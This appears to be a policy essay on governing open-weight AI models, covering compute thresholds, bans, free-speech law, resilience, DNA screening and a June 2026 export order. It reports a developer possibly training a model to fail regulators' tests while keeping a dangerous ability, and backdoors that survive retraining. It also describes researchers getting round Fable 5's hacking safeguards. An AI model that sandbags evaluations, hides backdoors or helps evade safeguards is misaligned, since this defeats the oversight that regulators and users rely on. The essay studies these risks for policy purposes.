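*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tries to find out how much harm is possible with AI models too small for chip controls to affect. The first part tracks how fast the model size needed for a given score is falling. Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's results on six tests. For each date, the study ranked the models that beat a given score by size and took the size a quarter of the way up from the smallest. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, apparently between 2024 and 2025. The individual tests showed similar trends.

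Next, Puri picked four kinds of campaign from the past and estimated what it would take to repeat them with models of up to 30 billion parameters:

- an email fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015
- a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum
- fake nude images in bulk, as made with the DeepNude app
- telephone fraud in a cloned voice, with the replies generated live

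Puri measured the computation needed to generate text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Dividing the total computation for a campaign's content by the campaign's duration gives the speed an attacker's hardware must reach. The simulation varied the number of messages, their length, the size of the model and the time available, then widened the range tenfold at both ends to allow for anything the estimate left out.

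A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop Mac chip, could handle much of the range of estimates for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay, covered even the upper estimates for all of them. Neither chip was under export control.

A rough calculation by hand supports this for the tweets. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. The largest version of the campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 30 billion parameters:

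- 100,000 × 100 = 10 million tokens
- 2 × 30 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations
- over 15 days, or about 1.3 million seconds, that is under half a trillion operations a second

A V100 chip can do more than ten trillion operations a second at peak, so there is plenty of capacity to spare even if the model uses it inefficiently.

The study shows that the need for computing power would not stop these campaigns, but it provides much less evidence of how far AI would increase them. The Ubiquiti simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to company email accounts, and somebody still has to set up 13,000 fake profiles. The original fraud and tweets also happened without modern language models. Puri concedes that developers may tune models this small to the benchmarks, and that nobody has fully proved they are good enough for the job. None of the four campaigns is a catastrophe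 of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, so the results can't show whether a small model could help with a pathogen.

### Why lowering the threshold would not help

An obvious response is to lower the compute thresholds until they catch small models too. Puri tested this by estimating the computation in five ordinary jobs:

| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |
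| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Recognising objects for four hours of self-driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for a day | 100 to 1,000 |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |

Puri concludes that all of these legitimate uses need more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. Lowering a computation threshold would therefore restrict legitimate users before it blocked any of the campaigns.

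That claim is too strong, by the study's own figures. The smallest simulated tweet campaign has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, written by a model with 2 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, it takes about 10,000 trillion operations, at least a hundred times the estimate for the call centre. The largest takes 600,000 trillion, which is within the range for the protein study. So ordinary jobs don't always take more operations than harmful ones. But the two overlap, and that is enough to defeat the proposal. Counting operations can't distinguish a propaganda campaign from a biology laboratory's work, so a limit that stopped the campaign would also stop the laboratory.

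The distance from current law is also enormous. The EU's training threshold is about 17 million times what the largest tweet campaign needs.

The study therefore strengthens the worry behind the first two premises but weakens the case for the most familiar remedy, which is to regulate models by the compute used to train them. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains why regulators liked this approach. Few companies could afford enough compute, the amount used gave a rough forecast of a model's abilities before training had finished, and chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. None of these advantages applies to small models. Kembery points out that in the EU, the developer of a model below the compute threshold mostly decides for itself whether release is safe.

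Compute still matters at the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation behind a model and its benchmark scores, which is a good reason to watch whoever has the most chips. Below the frontier, a regulator would have to test what each model can do. Puri warns that testing takes rare expertise, that tests go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail the regulator's tests while keeping the dangerous ability. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe, but it finds that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model.

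### What a ban would require

American policy had mostly left open weights unrestricted. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights covered only closed models, according to Just Security, and the Trump administration abandoned them in May 2025. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban imports of all AI models from China. Another bill before Congress in October 2025 would have required developers of the largest models to hand over whatever the government needed to evaluate them, and barred anyone who didn't comply from deploying a model, "including open-source release", Biometric Update reported. The penalty was at least $1 million a day. A daily fine can push a company to switch off a hosted model, but it can only deter the release of open weights, because the developer can't end the violation once they are published.

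The debate became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the most capable American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Information security does little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers that a hosted service gives its customers.

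People used the word "ban" for several different measures. In one, the government would forbid American developers to publish models above some level of capability. This is the purest form of control before release, and the developers are easy to find, but it wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores only slightly below Moonshot's best, so removing it would barely reduce the capability of the models the public can download.

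The government could also restrict Americans' use of Chinese models. One method, described by SiliconANGLE, is to put the Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect stop American companies from using their models without a licence. This would be fairly easy to enforce on large companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it would target the wrong people "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

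A government could also order the companies that distribute or host models to stop offering the files. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that this would work better than critics suppose. Somebody who wants a banned model has to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The article adds that gun laws improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is fair for large models, but a small model that thousands of people have already downloaded is easier to copy than a gun, so a ban on hosting it would mainly make it harder for new users to get. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes a similar view of export controls, which can still work after publication "but only at the right chokepoints".

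### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a licence to publish is a *prior restraint*, meaning that the government can stop a publication before it happens. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints on speech, so it matters a great deal whether a file of numbers counts as speech.

In the 1990s a federal court held that encryption source code was speech. An essay on Lawfare argues against extending that protection to model weights, because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights should not have First Amendment protection. Another Lawfare contributor disagrees, at least about language models, arguing that they are models of human expression and that rules restricting them should therefore face *strict scrutiny*,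 which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a rule and draw it as narrowly as possible. This contributor would accept less protection for a model of protein folding.

Courts could take either side, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) suggests designing any licensing scheme with free-speech protections from the start. In American law, these usually include a deadline for the official's decision and prompt review by a judge. A narrow rule would be safer either way. A ban on publishing expert-level virology models has a compelling reason and a clear limit, which would be hard to show for a ban on all capable open-weight models.

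Restrictions face legal obstacles besides free speech. An agency that wanted to license models would probably need a new act of Congress, because the Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban.

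### The industry's opposition

On 24 July 2026 many technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. It accepts the fourth premise, that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and altered versions are hard to trace, but rejects the conclusion. The letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed company might miss. The signatories also warn that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They want the government to pay for shared computing, data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

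More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Many had money at stake. According to reporting quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which make open models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, feared that tighter rules would lock in the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence.

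Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign the letter. In a statement, it denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". According to Capital Brief, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also supports export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

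Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objected that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. The objection is partly right. Testers can fairly judge a hosted model with its safeguards on, because users can't remove them, but they have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A model with a dangerous capability could then pass the test as a hosted service and fail it as a download, so requiring the same testing for both would ban publishing the weights exactly when the capability is dangerous. Amodei's position allows for that result, but most of the letter's signatories don't accept it.

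Others wanted to compete with Chinese models instead of restricting them. Brookings argued that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, as with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Reuters' *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks asked the administration in August for incentives to develop American open-weight models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That could lead most businesses to use safer models, but attackers could still use others.

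### Enforcement gets more intrusive as costs fall

One objection to restriction is that a government, like Toner's uranium inspectors, would have to watch more and more people to enforce the same limit.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that existing AI rules based on training compute could be light because they fell on a few rich companies and left users alone. If many more developers can reach dangerous capabilities, Caputo thinks the rules would either miss most of them or cover far too many people. If small models become capable of serious harm in ways nobody can predict, more monitoring may be the only option. Caputo worries that a government able to watch how people use such a basic technology would abuse that power.

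Puri's figures suggest that a government trying to prevent the simulated campaigns by controlling hardware would have to track desktop Macs and second-hand chips on eBay. Hendrycks and colleagues propose narrower controls, which cover high-end chips and models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and which would burden perhaps a few dozen companies. The objection applies to their proposal only once models with that capability can run on ordinary hardware. They would then have to give up the restriction or extend it to computers in people's homes.

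### What a few months are worth

Supporters of restriction can reply that their case never depended on it lasting. Even the four to seven months that AISI measured in cybersecurity is a long time for someone repairing hospital software.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do during it. If they need 12 months to prepare after a capability first appears at the frontier, and the public gets it after 5, they are exposed for 7 months. A rule that adds 3 months of delay cuts the exposure to 4 months, even though the capability still spreads. If defenders need only 4 months, the same rule makes legitimate users wait without improving protection. And if no defence is coming, as may be true of some pathogens, the rule postpones the harm without reducing it. A short delay is worth least in this last case, which is also where Hendrycks and colleagues most want control.

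The extra months also depend on every capable developer holding back. An American rule can delay American releases, and chip controls may slow Chinese ones, but Moonshot or Z.ai can end the delay by publishing a model's weights. The Chinese government could prevent that, and in July *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it was apparently considering export restrictions on the country's AI technology, including open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped for something similar, since China has as much reason as the United States to keep such tools from terrorists. Restrictions by both governments would cover the developers of nearly all the leading models and could delay the spread of these capabilities for longer than either government could alone.

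## The case for accepting the spread and preparing for it

Even a joint restriction by the United States and China would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because the cost of reproducing it would keep falling. Supporters of resilience therefore expect it to spread and want governments to use whatever time remains to build defences.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the argument for restriction: models are getting better at coding and science, those skills could help people attack infrastructure or make new biological weapons, some people will try, and society can't yet reliably stop them. But Toner rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore keep such models from spreading. The capability terrorists need is fixed, and as it gets cheaper, a government trying to withhold it has to watch more people each year with less success. In Toner's experience,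 many supporters of open models end their argument there, but the danger remains even if a ban fails, so society needs some other protection.

Toner proposes instead to use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. Suppose a laboratory's model reaches some capability in January and an open-weight model matches it in June. If nobody foresaw the capability, defenders have five months to prepare. If tests the previous July had shown that it was close, they have eleven. If developers also delay the open-weight model's release by three months, defenders have fourteen.

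There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide release, and Toner approves of limited restrictions for this purpose. The other is to forecast better, for example through *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Forecasting doesn't require rivals to cooperate, so an American laboratory's warning is useful whatever Moonshot publishes.

The two methods can work against each other, though. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that if governments react to bad news with improvised bans, a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to report them, and officials would lose time to prepare. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem.

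Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. The argument also does not cover loss of control of AI systems, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

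The dispute with supporters of restriction is partly about how long restrictions should last. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely, but finds that many other supporters, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. That is close to Toner's own position, provided that somebody uses the delay to prepare.

Restricting access to AI buys time, but nobody may use that time to prepare. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed because many vulnerable old people were still unvaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than Western ones. Restricting access also has drawbacks while it lasts. It holds back useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations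 into those with access and those without.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some products. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply by asking what makes an intervention extraordinary. They give three marks:

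- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, not harm that has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a toolmaker whose customers might include a criminal.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

These marks are matters of degree, and the more of them a measure has, the more justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest, and voluntary testing before release even more so. They give an older example of the second mark. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

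An American order of June 2026 has all three marks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, apparently because it worried about what attackers might do with them. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including businesses and government users in allied countries. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

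Kapoor and Narayanan also think restriction is fragile because it depends on a single point of control. It could fail if one technical advance made models much cheaper to train, and the damage would be worse in a society that had made no other preparations. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose three layers of control, but none of them stops the spread of a published model file small enough for a home computer.

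### Interrupting a harm after the capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea of resilience more exact by describing harm from AI as a chain of five events: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two events, while *adaptation* takes those as given and acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

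In their running example, a criminal targets an arms manufacturer with *spear phishing*, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person.

| Event | What happens | What can reduce the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal has a model write tailored emails to the company's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find; make punishment more likely |
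| First harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious messages, let very few people open the files and only with a colleague's approval |
| Wider effects | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies the weapon | Remedy: keep some false documents among the real ones; discourage staff with the unwritten know-how from working for the buyer |

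These measures work regardless of which model the criminal used or where it ran. They don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a yearly loss of $1 million. If AI makes attempts so cheap that their number rises tenfold, the loss becomes $10 million. If avoidance then halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls by a factor of eight to $1.25 million, which nearly cancels the effect of AI.

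Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. For loss of control, they suggest requiring human approval of high-stakes decisions. This goes somewhat further than Toner, but it addresses over-reliance on AI more than a system that actively resists control.

In this view, a society is resilient if it can keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure whether it works. Knowing the right response is often not enough. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

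### One order or a thousand budgets

Restriction is easier to put into practice. A president can sign an order binding a handful of companies, whereas resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, utilities and local governments to act, mostly with money they don't have.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, and use it to explain why governments underinvest in resilience. They think the American federal government has accumulated too many veto points and procedures to coordinate well the many decision-makers that resilience depends on. Restricting AI companies is simpler, and it satisfies people's sense of justice by putting the burden on those who created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, since governments will also need it to handle the next dangerous technology.

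Some of the institutions that need to prepare lack the procedures, money or staff to do it. Atanda (2026) reports in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. Hospitals, water companies and ports often spend too little on computer security and can't match banks' salaries for specialists. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will help them, because security firms have little reason to design products for such a small and varied group of customers. They want governments to pay for both the tools and the engineers to install them.

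But restriction has less of an advantage for open-weight models, because effective control would also need the agreement of a rival government in Beijing. Toner thinks it is partly an advantage that resilience involves many actors, since a state government or a company can start without waiting for an international agreement. Some security agencies already seem to be thinking this way. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action on AI threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

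### Engineered pathogens

The phishing calculation works because phishing does its damage through many small attacks, whereas a single release could cause a pandemic. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of releasing an engineered pathogen, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. Halving each group's chance to 5 percent lowers that chance only to about 40 percent. Partial defences still help, but they leave an unacceptable risk.

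There is also less time to prepare for pathogens, relative to the work required. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the owners of important software may have needed only a few weeks' head start after Anthropic announced Mythos. Vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer to prepare, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience to pathogens "nearly impossible".

Even so, restricting AI is not an adequate substitute. Fully open-source tools already make up 61.5 percent of the biological AI tools that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) classes as potentially dangerous. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, responding to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, says that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear programmes easier to monitor.

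Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene after an attacker has received advice from a model, when the attacker still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them. The most developed proposal of this kind is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene, because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on it or on its chemical relative RNA, and a small number of companies and countries supply the complex kinds. Screening is also a restriction, but it applies to a physical product that somebody has to manufacture, unlike a model file, which can be copied at no cost.

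The history of screening in the United States is a fair test of whether public programmes can keep up:

- In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups then began working on safeguards and had screening software by the mid-2000s, as recounted by Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.
- In 2010 the government issued its first comprehensive guidance for suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.
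- In April 2024 the White House published a framework telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, as a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.
- On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027.

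The last round alone will have taken 29 months from order to full effect, several times the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models in cybersecurity. A government that waits for a dangerous model before designing its response will probably be late. But suppliers had software to screen customers' orders more than fifteen years before language models could offer useful advice on biology, because the same safeguard works against a pathogen from any source. The best reply to the objection about time is that the slow measures can start before anyone knows which model will make them urgent.

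The new policy is strict for the federal grantees it covers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified. Benchtop machines that make DNA must refuse any job that the screening software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and the standards agency's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

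Biosecurity researchers cited in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), see further gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

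Screening can be useful without covering every supplier. IFP estimates that the risk falls meaningfully only if about 80 percent of them screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets that share as a goal for 2030, with 90 percent of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those recognise dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier has a 72 percent chance of being recognised. Someone who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, so the plan also calls for keeping that information uncertain.

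Support for a broader screening law is unusually wide. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening in June 2026, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. But screening is only one layer of protection, and it has taken more than twenty years to get this far.

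### Running a model unobserved

The case so far has been for tolerating the spread of AI. Some people think the spread is good, and would oppose restrictions even if they worked.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, defends open-weight models on grounds of political freedom in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's computers. A government can demand that record, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal it. Hosted services also usually require payment by bank card, which Gladstein says excludes billions of people. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without asking a company or telling a government.

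This is the same lack of oversight that worries regulators. A developer can't keep it for dissidents while removing it for criminals, because in both cases nobody else knows what the user is doing.

Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to power the AI assistants activists need, so for now the benefit goes mainly to people with better hardware. Authoritarian governments can also download open-weight models, and Gladstein describes how heavily China already uses AI for surveillance and censorship. China would have capable models even if nobody published weights, so restricting publication would hurt its dissidents more than its police. It is less clear who would lose more under a repressive government too poor to build its own models.

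People in freer countries want some of the same things. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for users of local models, found that these users value working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates that change how a model behaves. A background service like the one in Chrome offers the first two but not the third.

### Countries without their own computing power

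Governments can want independence for similar reasons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of public cloud regions, the places where cloud companies group their data centres. Only 30 countries had regions with the graphics chips AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries can't train an advanced model, but many can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions.

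The American order of June 2026 showed the danger of relying on hosted models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the country where a model is made can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several, along with negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. They also warn that open-weight models are vulnerable to political pressure. A government can't switch off a published file in another country, but it can still pressure companies not to host that file or publish the next one.

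A country that downloads a model also depends on whoever trained it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that retraining may fix every fault testers look for and still leave a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger.

Gomes also argues that restriction may move risk instead of reducing it. People who lose access to approved models may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or foreign providers, where regulators see less. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which proves that people evade controls but not that controls fail overall. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned, but a workplace ban is quite different from a national ban on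 model weights.

Gomes does not want models to spread without controls either. He accepts that the benefits of open weights are inseparable from their risks, and proposes building the controls into chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copying. This last rule would plainly restrict how people deploy a model, since they could no longer download it and run it on any machine, though Gomes says none of the rules would do so. For the most advanced models, the proposal is close to the compute security that Hendrycks and colleagues want, with international bodies sharing control.

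Poorer countries might gain a great deal from open-weight models but are badly placed to prepare for misuse. In the collection that Chan opens, Qi Haotian observes that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and AI-made misinformation and have fewer means of enforcing the law. Qi wants the United States and China to give them technical help, and to restrict clearly defined dangerous uses without limiting the spread of AI in general.

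## The case that control passes to hosts, app stores and software vendors

Defences like DNA screening take years to build, and many countries can't afford them. The third answer to the spread of AI relies instead on companies that people already deal with. Its supporters accept that capabilities spread, but point out that most people never download a model file. They use a website, an app or a feature of some other program, each provided by a company. On this view, as a capability spreads, control moves from the few laboratories that can train a model to the companies that deliver it.

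The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, makes this case in proposing an alternative to export controls. *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate overrates controls on chips and neglects the places where people encounter AI, including cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which the centre also published, calls on Washington to drop export controls that don't work and recognise that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

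The centre argues from a belief in markets, but others have money at stake. Anthropic gains if regulators trust hosted models more than open ones. GitHub and Cloudflare, which carry other people's software and web traffic, could face new duties if governments relied on intermediaries. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that both companies signed the industry letter against restricting open weights, and that Amazon, a cloud host that has invested in Anthropic, had not signed by late July.

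### What each company can see and stop

A *cloud host* has much more control when it rents out a finished model than when it rents out a bare machine. Requests to a finished model pass through the host's software, so the host can log or filter them, refuse a customer, or replace the model. If a customer instead rents a machine and installs a model on it, the host knows who is paying, for which chips and for how long, but normally not what the model writes. The host can still shut the machine down, which matters for the largest open-weight models because few people own enough graphics cards to hold one (Kimi K3 would take 44).

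A company that runs a *model library*, such as Hugging Face, can see what people upload and roughly how often others download it. It can delete a file, or require users to log in and identify themselves before downloading it. It can't control copies that people have already downloaded, and the same file may be on other sites.

An *app store* can reject an app or remove it from sale. In most countries, ordinary iPhone users then have no other way to install it, whereas Android phones and PCs accept programs from elsewhere. The store's reviewers see only how an app works on the day they test it. If the app sends requests to a hosted model, the developer can later change what the app does without submitting a new version.

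Payment firms see the seller and the amount but nothing the model produces. They can't alter software or stop free downloads, but a card network can stop most of a seller's income in many countries at once by cutting it off. App stores and payment firms have both acted against some makers of fake nude images.

*Operating-system vendors* have the most power over what runs on a device, and use it mainly against malicious software. They can block a program, warn the user before it opens, or replace a built-in AI model through an update. Microsoft or Apple could in principle also search disks for forbidden model files, much as some software recognises banknotes. The simplest method would compare each file's digital fingerprint with a list of forbidden ones. But compressing a model or retraining it slightly changes its fingerprint, so people would evade the list without trying. They could also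 switch to Linux, a free operating system that no single company controls. And searching everyone's private files is far more intrusive than refusing to host a model.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government tested how much control it had over a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went to a small number of organisations that used it for defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

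On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

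The two sides disagree about what led to this, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the method made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic described the method as a narrow trick that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known.

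Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Users did not have to install it and could not decline it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon method in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

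The order worked because Anthropic hosted Fable 5 as well as developing it. After one letter, Anthropic took a single evening to withdraw a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Less than three weeks later, the product came back altered for all of them.

The letter probably did not withdraw the capability that had worried officials. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as not cutting-edge. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had asked Lutnick whether open-weight models in unrestricted use had the same or a similar capability (Office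 of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Meanwhile, the organisations defending their networks with Mythos 5, whose abilities were rarer, had lost access to it for two weeks or more.

### Whether access is an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under its *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

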